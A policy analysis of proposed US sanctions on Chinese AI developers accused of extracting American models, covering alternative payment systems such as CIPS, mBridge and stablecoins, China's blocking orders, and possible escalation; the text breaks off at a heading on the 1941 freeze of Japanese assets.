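The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act (H.R. 8283) would set up a process for identifying foreigners who extract key technical features from closed American models, which people can use but not download. The government could then impose sanctions or other penalties on them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill unanimously in April 2026. Its sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, described model extraction as the latest form of Chinese theft of American intellectual property.

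A law like this would mean the government didn't have to argue that an answer sold to the public is a trade secret, a question PAIPA leaves open. The BLADE Act is a second bill in the same debate. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, have also published proposals.

Any such rule must distinguish theft from ordinary use, and the number of exchanges is a poor way to do that. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model, which cost them less than $500. They published everything, and nobody treated it as an attack. In February Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, three times as many as the Stanford team had used. A limit of several million exchanges would cover Moonshot but not DeepSeek, while a limit low enough to cover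 DeepSeek would come close to covering a university in Toronto that repeated the Stanford experiment on a slightly larger scale.

False identities make a better test. A company that opens thousands of accounts under invented names, after the seller has refused to serve it, knows it isn't allowed to buy. The test wouldn't cover students and most business customers, who have no reason to hide who they are. It also wouldn't cover a company that bought the same answers from a reseller and asked no questions, so the law would need a rule for those buyers as well.

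### The case against

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known opponent of restricting Chinese AI companies. In May 2025 he called the export controls on chips a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. He argues that the United States gains more when the world's developers, including those in China, build on American technology. Huang has a financial interest in this view because Nvidia sells that technology, but Huawei's growing AI business gives it some support.

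His argument applies less well to payments, since no Chinese company can create dollars. But a freeze on a leading developer would give every other Chinese lab a reason to move its contracts out of dollars before it was sanctioned too, and Washington would then have less leverage over them.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation of technology, has proposed amendments to the legislation. Narrower drafting would help protect foreign developers who use distillation legitimately. Distillation is a standard technique that almost every developer uses, often to make smaller and cheaper versions of its own models. If a law made the technique itself sound suspicious, banks and hosting companies might avoid foreign developers who had done nothing wrong, as banks did with Russian importers of clothes in 2024.

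Sanctions on Chinese developers would also hurt some American companies that use their models. Airbnb said in 2025 that it relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company that had a commercial agreement with Moonshot.

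If OFAC blocked Moonshot, that agreement would have to end, and any money due under it would go into a frozen account. The effect on Cursor's own model is less clear. Moonshot gives Kimi K2.5 away under a licence whose main condition is that very large users display the model's name. A cautious lawyer might say that Cursor was still using property in which Moonshot has an interest. OFAC could remove the doubt with a general licence that let Americans keep using models they already had, as long as they paid Moonshot nothing. Cursor would then be protected, and Moonshot would lose only its American income.

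Sanctions would have even less effect on copies outside the United States. Someone in Jakarta who has downloaded Kimi can run it on local computers without paying anyone, so no bank is involved. OFAC lists people, companies and sometimes ships, which have owners and registration numbers, but a model is easy to rename. A developer can also train it further or merge it with another, as Cursor did when it turned Kimi into Composer. After a few rounds of this, even an expert may struggle to tell whose model it is.

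## Can a developer pay and be paid without dollars?

If OFAC froze Moonshot's dollars, the company would still owe rent to data centres abroad and want to collect payments from foreign customers. Several payment systems can move money between countries without a bank in New York. Most can handle far larger sums than an AI developer needs, but a seller still has to be willing to accept the payment.

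### Yuan through CIPS

China launched CIPS, its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, in 2015. Unlike SWIFT, CIPS settles payments as well as carrying messages about them. If the Beijing company and its Malaysian data-centre operator agree on a price of 267 million yuan instead of $40 million, China Merchants Bank deducts the sum from the company's balance and sends an instruction to CIPS. CIPS moves the yuan from China Merchants' account in the system to the account of a bank that handles yuan for Maybank. That bank credits Maybank, which credits the operator. No American bank handles the money, so none can freeze it.

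Only direct participants have accounts in CIPS. At the end of August 2026, it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, according to People's Daily Online's Arabic edition (2026). Most non-Chinese banks are indirect participants and send their instructions to a direct participant through SWIFT (Chorzempa, 2026, *Testimony of Martin Chorzempa before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). Reliance on SWIFT is shrinking. An estimated 80% of CIPS payments came with a SWIFT message in 2022 (Steil, *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*), but direct participants, whose number has grown quickly since then, can use CIPS's own messages.

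CIPS carried 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). That is roughly $130 billion per working day, or about 6% of what CHIPS carries in New York. Much of it has little to do with trade. Bond investment makes up 46% of cross-border yuan transactions, according to a Goldman Sachs report cited in the same article. China now settles about 30% of its goods trade in yuan, up from 13% in 2019.

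The operator in Kuala Lumpur could spend some yuan on servers and cooling equipment from China. But if it borrowed dollars to buy Nvidia chips, it must sell most of its yuan for dollars to repay the loan, and those dollars will normally settle in New York. A cautious bank might refuse the exchange if it knew the yuan came from a company on the SDN List. Many sellers also don't want yuan. Chorzempa cites a Bank of China survey in which 57% of China's trading partners "mostly" or "fully" accepted the currency in 2024, slightly fewer than the year before.

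CIPS also doesn't protect its members from secondary sanctions. The Chinese subsidiaries of HSBC, Citibank and BNP Paribas were among its first 19 direct participants, and all three groups have strong reasons to obey OFAC. Payments in yuan are less visible to US authorities, as Fortune's *China's unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) points out, but Washington has other ways to learn about them. It found out about Bank of Kunlun's Iranian business even though that business needed no dollars.

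### Russia's SPFS

Russia's central bank created SPFS, a messaging system similar to SWIFT, in 2014, after Western politicians discussed cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT. By the start of 2024 it had 557 users, including 159 foreign ones in 20 countries. Like SWIFT, it doesn't move money, so banks that use it still need accounts with each other in a currency both will accept.

In November 2024 OFAC warned foreign banks that it regarded joining SPFS as a red flag and might sanction banks that did so. Membership is therefore a risk in itself for a bank with American business. SPFS could help Sberbank send payment instructions abroad, but it would be of little use to a Chinese developer because Chinese banks already have CIPS.

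### The digital yuan and mBridge

China's central bank introduced the digital yuan, an electronic form of the country's currency, for domestic payments. Users had made payments worth about 16.7 trillion yuan with it by the end of November 2025, according to The Next Web's *China signs up 26 financial institutions for digital-yuan cross-border payments*. Chorzempa says a recent redesign has made it look much more like an ordinary bank deposit.

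Two newer platforms handle cross-border payments in the e-CNY, China's digital currency. One, CBETS, belongs to a company that operates under the guidance of the central bank's digital currency institute. It signed up its first 26 direct participants in June 2026, including Standard Chartered's Chinese subsidiary and branches of Chinese banks in Thailand, Singapore, Laos and Qatar (Xinhua's *26 financial institutions sign on as direct participants with e-CNY Center International* (2026)). Xinhua says CBETS cuts settlement time from several working days to a few hours.

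The other, mBridge, is a shared platform for several central banks' digital currencies. A Chinese bank can send digital yuan to a Thai bank without a correspondent bank, and the platform records the new owner. If the Thai bank wants baht, the two banks can swap currencies on the platform and settle both sides at the same moment. Shanghai Securities News' *数字人民币借"桥"出海提速* (2026) cites an insider at a large Chinese bank who said the fastest payments took seven seconds and that the platform cut costs by more than half.

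The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) helped develop mBridge with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 it announced that it had "graduated out" of the project. The BIS denied that politics was the reason, but mBridge had become more controversial because Russia was promoting a similarly named scheme, BRICS Bridge, to get around sanctions. *Kiffmeister's #Fintech Daily Digest (20260920)* reports that Saudi Arabia's central bank left in May 2025 after finishing a trial (kiffmeister, 2026). The Saudi central bank told a newspaper that its role had been limited from the start (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026). Macau has since joined.

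Since the BIS left, the partners have published few figures. Chorzempa cites a Chinese central banker's statement that mBridge had handled 4,047 transactions worth 387.2 billion yuan as of November 2025, and that 95.3% of them were in yuan. Other members therefore seem to use it mostly to trade with China, not with each other. Wu (2026) reports in *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform's largest transfers yet* that the total reached nearly 500 billion yuan by the end of 2025 and passed 600 billion by late June 2026. These totals are rounded, but they suggest that mBridge carried about as much in the last weeks of 2025 as in the following six months, which fits poorly with Chinese forecasts of rapid growth in 2026. In its first two years of regular use, mBridge carried less in total than CIPS carries on an average day.

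Malaysia isn't a member of mBridge, so the $40 million payment could not go through it directly. Thailand is a member, and the US government has accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips there. A Thai bank could receive digital yuan for a data centre's rent within seconds, but it could still lose its US accounts for serving a sanctioned customer.

### Dollar stablecoins

Payments in dollar stablecoins also bypass correspondent banks, because owners transfer the coins on a blockchain, a shared record of who owns what. Stablecoins were worth around $300 billion in total in April 2026, and nearly all of that value was linked to the dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC.

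For a company under sanctions, the main drawback of stablecoins is that the issuer can freeze them. In March 2025 Tether froze about $28 million at Garantex, a Russian exchange under US sanctions, and Garantex suspended its services. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed that July, requires the issuers it regulates to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order. A sanctioned developer that kept its money in stablecoins would be relying on an issuer with strong reasons to cooperate with OFAC.

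Chinese law is a second obstacle. Mainland China has banned cryptocurrency business, including stablecoins, since 2021. Hong Kong passed a law in 2025 to license stablecoin issuers. The Chinese technology companies Ant Group and JD.com hoped to issue stablecoins there, but regulators in Beijing reportedly ordered them to stop. The licences went instead to HSBC and a joint venture that includes Standard Chartered, neither of which is likely to serve a company on the SDN List. A Chinese developer that used stablecoins could therefore get into trouble with both the Chinese and US governments.

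### Rouble tokens

A7A5 is a stablecoin tied to the rouble. The Russian company A7 launched it in Kyrgyzstan in early 2025 as part of a payment network it runs with PSB, a state-owned bank that serves Russia's defence industry.

Estimates of A7A5's use conflict. PSB's chairman put total turnover at about $140 billion, while FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, counted at least $179.1 billion between February 2025 and June 2026 (EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026)). But in July 2026 the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал reported that trading in the token had fallen by 96% after American and European sanctions. *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna* (Staunstrup, 2026) concludes that PSB's figure and a similar fall reported by Elliptic, a blockchain analysis company, can't both be right, but they can,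 because total turnover since the launch never goes down, even if hardly anyone still uses the token. Total turnover also counts the same money every time it moves, so it is a poor measure of how much trade A7A5 paid for.

On 1 October 2026 OFAC sanctioned the A7 network as a transnational criminal organisation, and FinCEN proposed a ban on transfers involving its agents in other countries (*Treasury Targets A7 Network Shadow Banking Ring Used by Iran* (2026)). These agents had handled more than $17 billion in eighteen months, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026). Russia's government still seems to support the network, since three senior officials joined its board two weeks later (The Moscow Times' *Russian Ministers Join Board of Key Trade Payments Firm A7* (2026)).

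Few sellers outside Russia want roubles. *Episode 4* of a podcast from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes A7A5 as a way to move from roubles into USDT. Many users therefore end up with a dollar token that Tether can freeze. A Chinese developer with no roubles has no reason to use A7A5.

### What a developer has to buy

The table applies these options to a Chinese developer on the SDN List. It assumes that the developer has at least one Chinese bank.

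| Payment | Could it be in yuan? | Who else takes a risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and electricity in China | Yes, and it usually is already | The developer's bank |
| Chinese chips and computing | Yes | The Chinese supplier and its bank |
| Rented Nvidia chips abroad | Yes, if the operator agrees | The operator, its bank and its lenders |
| Subscriptions from foreign users | Sometimes | Banks, card networks and app stores |
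| Investment from abroad | Seldom | The investor and its bank |

Even the first two rows depend on a bank that will keep the developer as a customer. After the United States sanctioned Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's leader, in 2020, she said she had no bank account and kept piles of cash at home. Her salary was in Hong Kong dollars, but the banks there feared losing access to US dollars. A laboratory in Beijing would be in a much stronger position, because the Chinese government could tell a bank with little foreign business to serve it. Large companies in China have also borrowed in yuan during disputes with the US government. Hengli Petrochemical, whose refinery in Dalian came under US sanctions in April 2026, said that month that it expected 235 billion yuan of bank credit for the year, several hundred times the hypothetical lab's annual staff spending.

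Rented Nvidia chips are the hardest to replace. At the earlier price, the lab with 8,000 B300s owes its Malaysian operator about 3.4 billion yuan a year. Even if the operator lost 1% exchanging the yuan for dollars, the cost would be around $5 million, which the lab could easily cover by paying a higher rent. The operator would worry more about losing its bank account or being unable to buy more chips from Nvidia. Being paid in yuan also wouldn't exempt the operator from the November licence rule.

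A smuggler of restricted chips faces the same problem, but already risks prosecution and may be happy to take yuan, especially if the goods are going to China anyway. An established cloud company has more to lose and would probably want a licence first. Alternative payment systems are therefore most useful for deals with sellers who have already accepted the legal risk, and make little difference to whether others will sell.

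Getting paid by foreign customers is a separate problem. Customers with a Chinese payment app could pay in yuan, but most people in Jakarta, for example, don't have one. UnionPay, China's main card network, works in many countries, but it reportedly refused to work with the Russian bank Sberbank in April 2022 for fear of secondary sanctions. It might be more willing to serve a Chinese company. The developer could also sell its model to business customers through a Chinese cloud company, but that company would then face the sanctions risk.

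### Do sanctions drive countries away from the dollar?

A freeze on an AI developer could weaken Washington's power over everyone else if every use of sanctions pushed more trade out of the dollar. In *Bucking the Buck* (2023), the political scientist Daniel McDowell makes the best-known case that sanctions have this effect. He argues that they add a political risk to holding dollars, and he found that governments under US sanctions tended to put more of their reserves into gold.

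Russia is the clearest example of an attempt to reduce reliance on the dollar. Its central bank cut the dollar's share of its reserves from 43.7% to 21.9% in the second quarter of 2018, as the US sanctioned the aluminium company Rusal. But it moved much of that money into euros, which the EU froze in 2022. McDowell found that such attempts had mixed results.

Gold purchases give the argument only limited support. The World Gold Council, an industry body, estimates that central banks bought over 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the average of the previous decade, and 863 tonnes in 2025. The freeze on Russia's reserves is a plausible reason for some of this, because no foreign government can freeze gold that a country keeps at home. But the largest buyer in both 2024 and 2025 was Poland, a close American ally with little reason to fear US sanctions. Inflation, the war in Ukraine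 and a rising gold price could explain its purchases better. Gold is also impractical for paying monthly computing bills.

The yuan's share of SWIFT payments fell from a peak of 4.7% in July 2024 to 3.26% in August 2026 (EconoTimes, *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure*, 2026). Steil argues that this decline is misleading because banks now send more of their messages through CIPS. China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, puts the yuan's share of global payments at 6% to 7% if the count includes CIPS and transfers inside banks (Ding, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*, 2026). That estimate is fair only if it also counts the dollar and euro payments that SWIFT misses.

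CIPS's growth has been uneven. The value of its payments grew by an average of 59% a year between 2016 and 2024, when it reached 175 trillion yuan (Light (2025), in *Turning Chinese*). Light expected 216 trillion in 2025, but growth that year must have been under 5%, because the 182.8 trillion processed in the first ten months of 2026 already exceeded the 2025 total. At that pace, 2026 would end at around 219 trillion, a rise of at least 20%. Chorzempa suggests that the Iran war may explain a jump in March, when the daily average reached 920.5 billion yuan. The average later fell back to 674 billion, according to FXC Intelligence (2026).

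Companies also use yuan for reasons other than fear of sanctions. Chinese regulators reportedly told banks in 2025 that at least 40% of their trade lending should be in yuan. Chinese interest rates have been well below American ones, which makes yuan loans attractive.

The evidence against a flight from the dollar is stronger. Between 2013 and 2025, a period that included the sanctions on Iran, Huawei and Russia, the dollar's share of currency trades rose from 87% to 89%. The yuan's share rose from 2% to 8.5%, but that gain came entirely from currencies other than the dollar. The dollar's share of the world's known foreign-exchange reserves has been falling for a quarter of a century, but it was still about 57% in late 2025, while the yuan's was only about 2%.

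Chorzempa thinks China could help the yuan most by loosening its capital controls, the rules that limit how much money can enter or leave the country. A foreign company with a lot of yuan can't be sure of getting its money out of China in a crisis, which is when it would most want to. China's leaders have repeatedly chosen to keep these controls. Phenomenal World (2025) describes their payment systems as an attempt to expand trade in yuan without giving up the controls.

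Investors also have fewer ways to protect themselves against changes in the yuan's value or in Chinese interest rates. The yuan accounts for only about 1% of trading in interest-rate derivatives, which companies use to manage the risk of changing rates. The South African rand accounts for more. Yuan deposits in the main offshore markets reached a record of about 1.8 trillion yuan ($270 billion) in early 2026, according to the summary published with Ding's article. The US government bond market is around a hundred times larger.

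Sanctions thus seem to lead governments to build backup payment routes more than to abandon the dollar. Chorzempa expects exporters to test Chinese systems on a small scale, in case broad sanctions on China make them necessary, and to keep using dollars until then. Even these small tests would weaken American sanctions somewhat, because a working route is much easier to expand in an emergency.

### Replacing the dollar or serving a few companies

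To replace the dollar, the yuan would need foreigners willing to hold huge amounts of it and free to take it out of China. IAI, an Italian research institute, describes a much narrower arrangement, in which Chinese organisations supply most of the yuan abroad, take most of it back and run the system that clears it. This dependence on Chinese organisations is a serious weakness in a world currency, but it hardly matters to a Chinese developer paying a Chinese supplier's subsidiary in Singapore.

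The amounts are tiny for these systems. The hypothetical lab needed $559 million a year in dollars, or about 3.7 billion yuan. CIPS moves more than two hundred times that annual sum on an average day. In June 2026 Bank of China sent a single payment of 11.3 billion yuan over mBridge, enough to cover the lab's dollar costs for three years.

A few sanctioned developers could manage with one or two banks that do little American business, as Iran did for years with Bank of Kunlun. Replacing data centres that have thousands of Nvidia chips would be harder, because their owners depend on American technology no matter how they are paid. If Chinese chips become good enough for most training, the developers will need those data centres much less, and a freeze could lose most of its effect on their research even if the dollar's share of world payments doesn't change.

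## How could China retaliate, and how might financial conflict escalate?

A sanctioned AI lab in Beijing could probably find a Chinese bank willing to handle its money. The US government would then have to decide whether to punish the bank, and the Chinese government would have to decide how to respond. The two governments came close to such a confrontation over Iranian oil in spring 2026.

On 24 April OFAC put Hengli Petrochemical's Dalian refinery on the SDN List. Hengli is the second-largest of China's "teapots", the independent refineries that buy most of Iran's crude. The U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Global Network Fueling Iran’s Oil Trade and Shadow Fleet* accuses it of buying billions of dollars of Iranian oil, some of it through a company that sells oil for Iran's armed forces. Hengli denies trading with Iran and says it pays for its crude in yuan, according to Caixin's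 *China Counters U.S. Sanctions on Refineries With Blocking Order* (2026). OFAC had already listed four other teapots since March 2025.

The Treasury was also pressuring banks. On 15 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said two Chinese banks, which he didn't name, had received letters threatening secondary sanctions if the Treasury could prove that Iranian money was flowing through their accounts (Bloomberg, *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk*, 2026). On 28 April OFAC's *Sanctions Risk of Dealing with Teapot Oil Refineries* (2026) named all five refineries and warned that foreign banks risked sanctions for dealing with them. It also suggested that banks explain the risk to their correspondent banks in China.

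China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 2 May with its first blocking order, which forbids compliance with the US sanctions on the five refineries. The ministry had held the power to issue such orders since 2021.

### What the order requires of a bank

The order binds Chinese citizens and companies registered in China, including foreign banks' Chinese subsidiaries. Lawyers disagree about whether it also binds foreigners living in China. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* says it doesn't, while Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) says it does. The ministry can warn or fine a company that disobeys. A company may ask for an exemption, and the ministry must normally decide within 30 days.

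Chinese companies can also sue anyone who causes them losses by obeying the US sanctions. Suppose Maybank has promised to pay Hengli under a letter of credit in yuan. If it pays, Washington may close Maybank's account at JPMorgan Chase. If it refuses because of the sanctions, Hengli can sue in China, and a court there could seize the assets of Maybank's Chinese branches. Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) gives a similar example and predicts that international banks will tend to obey the United States. That seems right for most banks, because losing a lawsuit costs a limited sum, while losing a correspondent account could end most of a bank's dollar business.

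Stephenson Harwood also reads the order as aimed at secondary sanctions. Citibank in New York must still freeze Hengli's dollars, so the order mainly protects the refinery's business in yuan and other currencies.

Companies have brought such lawsuits. A Chinese company sued a Swiss one that had suspended a payment because of US sanctions, and the dispute ended only after the Swiss company obtained a licence from OFAC and paid. Cases against banks may be harder to prove, since a bank could truthfully say it refused a loan because sanctions had made the refinery a bad credit risk. The European Union's highest court faced the same problem in a 2021 case about an Iranian bank. It ruled that a company may end a contract without giving a reason, but must prove it had another motive if the evidence suggests that it was obeying US sanctions.

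If OFAC listed Moonshot, Beijing could issue the same kind of order for it. The order would give Moonshot's Chinese bank a legal reason to keep it as a customer, but would do little to persuade a Malaysian data centre with no business in China to do the same.

### What the regulator told the banks

China's financial regulator, however, had orally advised the country's largest banks to pause new yuan loans to the five refineries and review their business with them, but not to call in existing loans, according to Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. It gave this advice before the holiday weekend that began on 1 May, when the order was not yet in force, and described the pause as temporary while banks waited for further guidance.

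Still, the advice is consistent with how China's biggest state banks have acted before. They left Iranian business to Bank of Kunlun and have obeyed US sanctions on North Korea and on Hong Kong officials. A pause on new loans also suits a bank under pressure from two governments, because it gives Washington some of what it wants and the bank can describe it as ordinary caution.

Fortune reported that in early May Hengli's lenders were asking the regulator what the blocking order meant for them. There is no good public evidence on whether they resumed lending. On 5 May Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that any foreign bank enabling Iran would face secondary sanctions, and new sanctions on companies in China and Hong Kong followed on 8 and 11 May, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update*. President Trump then flew to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping, and neither government appears to have forced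 a resolution.

### Why the August campaign spared China's large banks

The sanctions that opened Operation Economic Outcast on 24 August covered nearly 60 targets, including companies in mainland China and Hong Kong, but no large Chinese bank. Leaving those banks out was a large gap, because China buys 80% to 90% of Iran's oil exports. Leland Miller, who sits on a commission that advises Congress on China, said the United States couldn't wage meaningful economic warfare on Iran while ignoring its main customer.

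Most of the analysts quoted in *The U.S. declared an ‘onslaught’ on Iran. China’s banks got a pass* (Tang and Amiri, 2026) attribute the omission of China's banks to diplomacy. Xi was due in Washington the next month, and Trump wanted to keep the trade truce. Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, a think tank, thought China might quietly buy less Iranian oil if the aim was a settlement rather than the fall of Iran's government.

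Bessent also acknowledged that moving too fast and too hard could bring down the global financial system, as Roy and Sykes (2026) report in *World mostly shrugs off Bessent’s ‘D-Day’ Iran sanctions threat*. But he denied that Washington was afraid to confront China, and told Hussein (2026), in *U.S. plans to sanction another bank*, that all options were on the table. On 27 August, Trump had hinted at sanctions on Chinese banks, but the Treasury then sanctioned Golden Global, which Shakil, Lawder and Shalal (2026) describe in *US sanctions Turkish bank, two subsidiaries in latest pressure on Iran* as a small Turkish investment bank.

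China's blocking order may have added to this caution, but it can't be the main cause, because Washington had avoided sanctions on China's biggest banks for years before the order. If Washington wouldn't cut off one of these banks during a war with Iran, it is hard to believe it would cut one off for serving Moonshot. The May advice suggests that a threat can make banks careful even if Washington is unlikely to carry it out, though the effect may be weaker when the customer is a leading Chinese technology company.

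### If Washington cut off a large bank

China's four largest banks are the four largest in the world, and the state controls all of them. The biggest, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), had about $6.7 trillion in assets at the end of 2024. That was two-thirds more than JPMorgan Chase had, and more than ten times what Sberbank had before Russia invaded Ukraine. The four Chinese banks together had about $23 trillion, almost as much as all American commercial banks combined.

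Most of that is in yuan, but the dollar business is still very large. Foreign-currency deposits in China, mostly dollars, came to about $850 billion at the end of 2024. China's goods trade was worth roughly $6.35 trillion in 2025. If about 30% of it was in yuan, the rest came to $4.4 trillion, or about $18 billion per working day, mostly in dollars. A bank that handled a fifth of this would process around $3.6 billion a day. (The fifth is a guess, since the banks don't publish comparable figures.)

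Suppose a shop chain in Ohio owes $200,000 to a toy factory in Dongguan that banks with ICBC. If ICBC lost its US accounts, the chain's bank could no longer send the money to the factory's account. The factory could open an account at another Chinese bank, but many of ICBC's more than 12 million business customers would be trying to do the same, and the other banks would worry about losing their own US accounts. Some exporters would ship on credit for a while, as Iran did for India in 2011. If the disruption lasted for months, American companies would run short of parts and goods. The United States imported about $308 billion of goods from China in 2025, even after a year of high tariffs.

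For Hong Kong, the most dangerous target would be Bank of China. It owns about 66% of Bank of China (Hong Kong), so under OFAC's 50 percent rule a full freeze would cover that bank too. Bank of China (Hong Kong) clears yuan payments in the territory and is one of three commercial banks that issue its banknotes. To issue them, it must hand US dollars to the HKMA at a fixed rate of 7.80 Hong Kong dollars each, which a frozen bank couldn't easily do. The HKMA has more than $400 billion in reserves and the other two banks could issue more notes, so the currency's peg to the dollar might survive, but depositors might withdraw their money before that was clear. In 2020 some of Trump's advisers reportedly discussed attacking the peg by limiting Hong Kong banks' access to dollars, but others objected that this would be hard to do and would hurt American banks.

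The damage would also reach American markets. In November 2023 hackers disabled the computers of ICBC's brokerage in New York, which settles trades in US government bonds. The brokerage couldn't complete its trades normally and owed Bank of New York Mellon $9 billion until its parent sent money. Sanctions on ICBC could cause a similar failure and prevent the parent from helping.

China could also sell its US government bonds, which were worth about $700 billion in late 2025. This threat is probably weaker than it sounds. The bonds are less than 3% of the market, and selling them quickly would lower the price China received. The Federal Reserve could also buy them, as it bought more than $1 trillion of US government bonds in under two months in 2020. But China might sell anyway if it feared that Washington would freeze its reserves, as it did Russia's.

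Washington could reduce the disruption by issuing licences and giving long notice, or by banning only certain accounts. It could also target a small bank, as it did with Bank of Kunlun. That would do the United States little harm, but Beijing could probably find another bank to serve the lab.

### China's replies outside finance

China retaliates mostly by restricting goods, access to its own market and cooperation with foreign governments, because it can't cut American companies off from a currency they need.

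In April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued two sets of regulations. Order 834 covers the security of supply chains, and Order 835 covers foreign laws that China thinks reach too far beyond their borders. China first used Order 835 on 15 May, against an EU investigation into subsidies for Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. Unlike the blocking order for the refineries, that decision forbids any organisation or individual from helping with the investigation, and Debevoise thinks it arguably applies outside China. A similar decision about an AI developer could let the developer sue a data centre in Malaysia for obeying OFAC, provided the centre or its owner had assets in China worth seizing.

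Debevoise sees Beijing's use of the older, narrower rules for the refineries as a sign of restraint. Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s Expanding Sanctions Shield* (2026) also predicts that Beijing will enforce the new rules cautiously and use them mainly as a deterrent. Beijing has reason to be cautious, since foreign companies that can't obey both governments may leave China.

| Date in 2026 | What China objected to | Its reply |
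|---|---|---|
| 2 May | US sanctions on five refineries | First blocking order |
| 15 May | EU investigation of Nuctech | First use of Order 835 |
| 5 August | US measures over forced labour and telecoms security, among others | Stricter export controls on drone parts, bans on dealing with seven American organisations, an investigation of imported office equipment |
| 20 October | US federal ban on Chinese AI products, and sanctions over trade secrets | Protest and a demand to withdraw both |

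In its August package, China chose to punish private companies that help enforce US rules, making such work risky. The targets included Altana, which sells software that companies use to check their suppliers for links to forced labour in Xinjiang, and Compliance Testing, which had assisted the US telecoms regulator, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). Banks also help enforce US rules, but none was on the August list.

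China has so far done less about AI. Global Times, a state newspaper, included in its list of American provocations a July report that the Trump administration might ban leading Chinese models, but nothing in the August package responded to it directly. In October the Commerce Ministry objected to the trade-secret sanctions on Chinese companies and to an order for US civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports the usual promise to take "all necessary measures" but no specific penalty. But the sanctioned companies were small. A freeze on Alibaba or DeepSeek would embarrass Beijing much more and would probably bring a stronger response.

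### Rare earths

China could probably retaliate most powerfully by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and industrial motors. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during the tariff war, it began to require licences for exports of seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, Ford had to stop making one of its cars in Chicago because it lacked magnets.

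In October 2025 China announced rules that would have covered goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Exports for making advanced chips, or for AI with possible military uses, would have needed case-by-case approval. After Trump and Xi met that month, China suspended the rules for a year, and Washington suspended an expansion of its Entity List. The mutual suspension is good evidence that China's threat had some force, though tariffs and soya bean purchases were also part of the deal.

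A Chinese cut-off of rare earth exports would hurt American AI developers only indirectly. Chips contain little of these metals, but chip factories need them in polishing materials and machine parts, and data centres need them in hard drives and cooling fans. Companies keep stockpiles, so the cut-off might take months to affect computing, whereas a bank can stop a payment the same day.

In June 2026 China put ten American organisations, including the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, on its export control list. The decision also forbids people in other countries to pass on to these organisations Chinese goods with military uses, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*. China is claiming a power over foreigners much like the one it calls unlawful when Washington uses it. The list includes companies that are trying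 to reduce America's dependence on Chinese supplies. If they succeed, China will lose some of this leverage, as Washington lost some of its own when Huawei found Chinese chips.

### Why threats between rivals often fail

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each newcomer gains most by joining the best-connected members. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Dollar clearing in New York lets the US government do both, while China's rare earth refineries mainly let Beijing shut others out.

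The theory explains who can hurt whom, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the target gives in. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that countries that expect to clash again worry about more than the immediate harm from a dispute, because a concession makes the opponent stronger and may encourage further demands.

Suppose sanctions would make the target lose 10 and the country imposing them lose 2, while a concession would transfer 8 from the target to that country. A friendly target concedes, because losing 8 is better than losing 10. Now suppose the two are rivals, and each counts half of the other's gain as its own loss and half of the other's loss as its own gain. The target then counts conceding as a loss of 12 (8 + 4) and holding out as a loss of 9 (10 − 1), so it refuses. The country imposing sanctions loses 2 but counts half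 of the target's loss of 10 as a gain, so it comes out 3 ahead even without a concession. Rivals therefore impose sanctions often but gain little in concessions.

Drezner's cases included both Koreas. In the mid-1970s South Korea, an American ally, gave up a French plant for extracting plutonium after Washington threatened its financing and security ties. North Korea held out for much longer in the 1990s and received promises of fuel and reactors in return for freezing its nuclear program.

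ZTE gave in to Washington within weeks, but the terms required China to give up little. A demand that a leading Chinese lab stop a training run would matter more to China because it would affect its position against the United States, its main rival. China could also issue a blocking order making it illegal for Chinese companies to help carry out the sanctions used to enforce the demand.

### The freeze of Japanese assets in 1941

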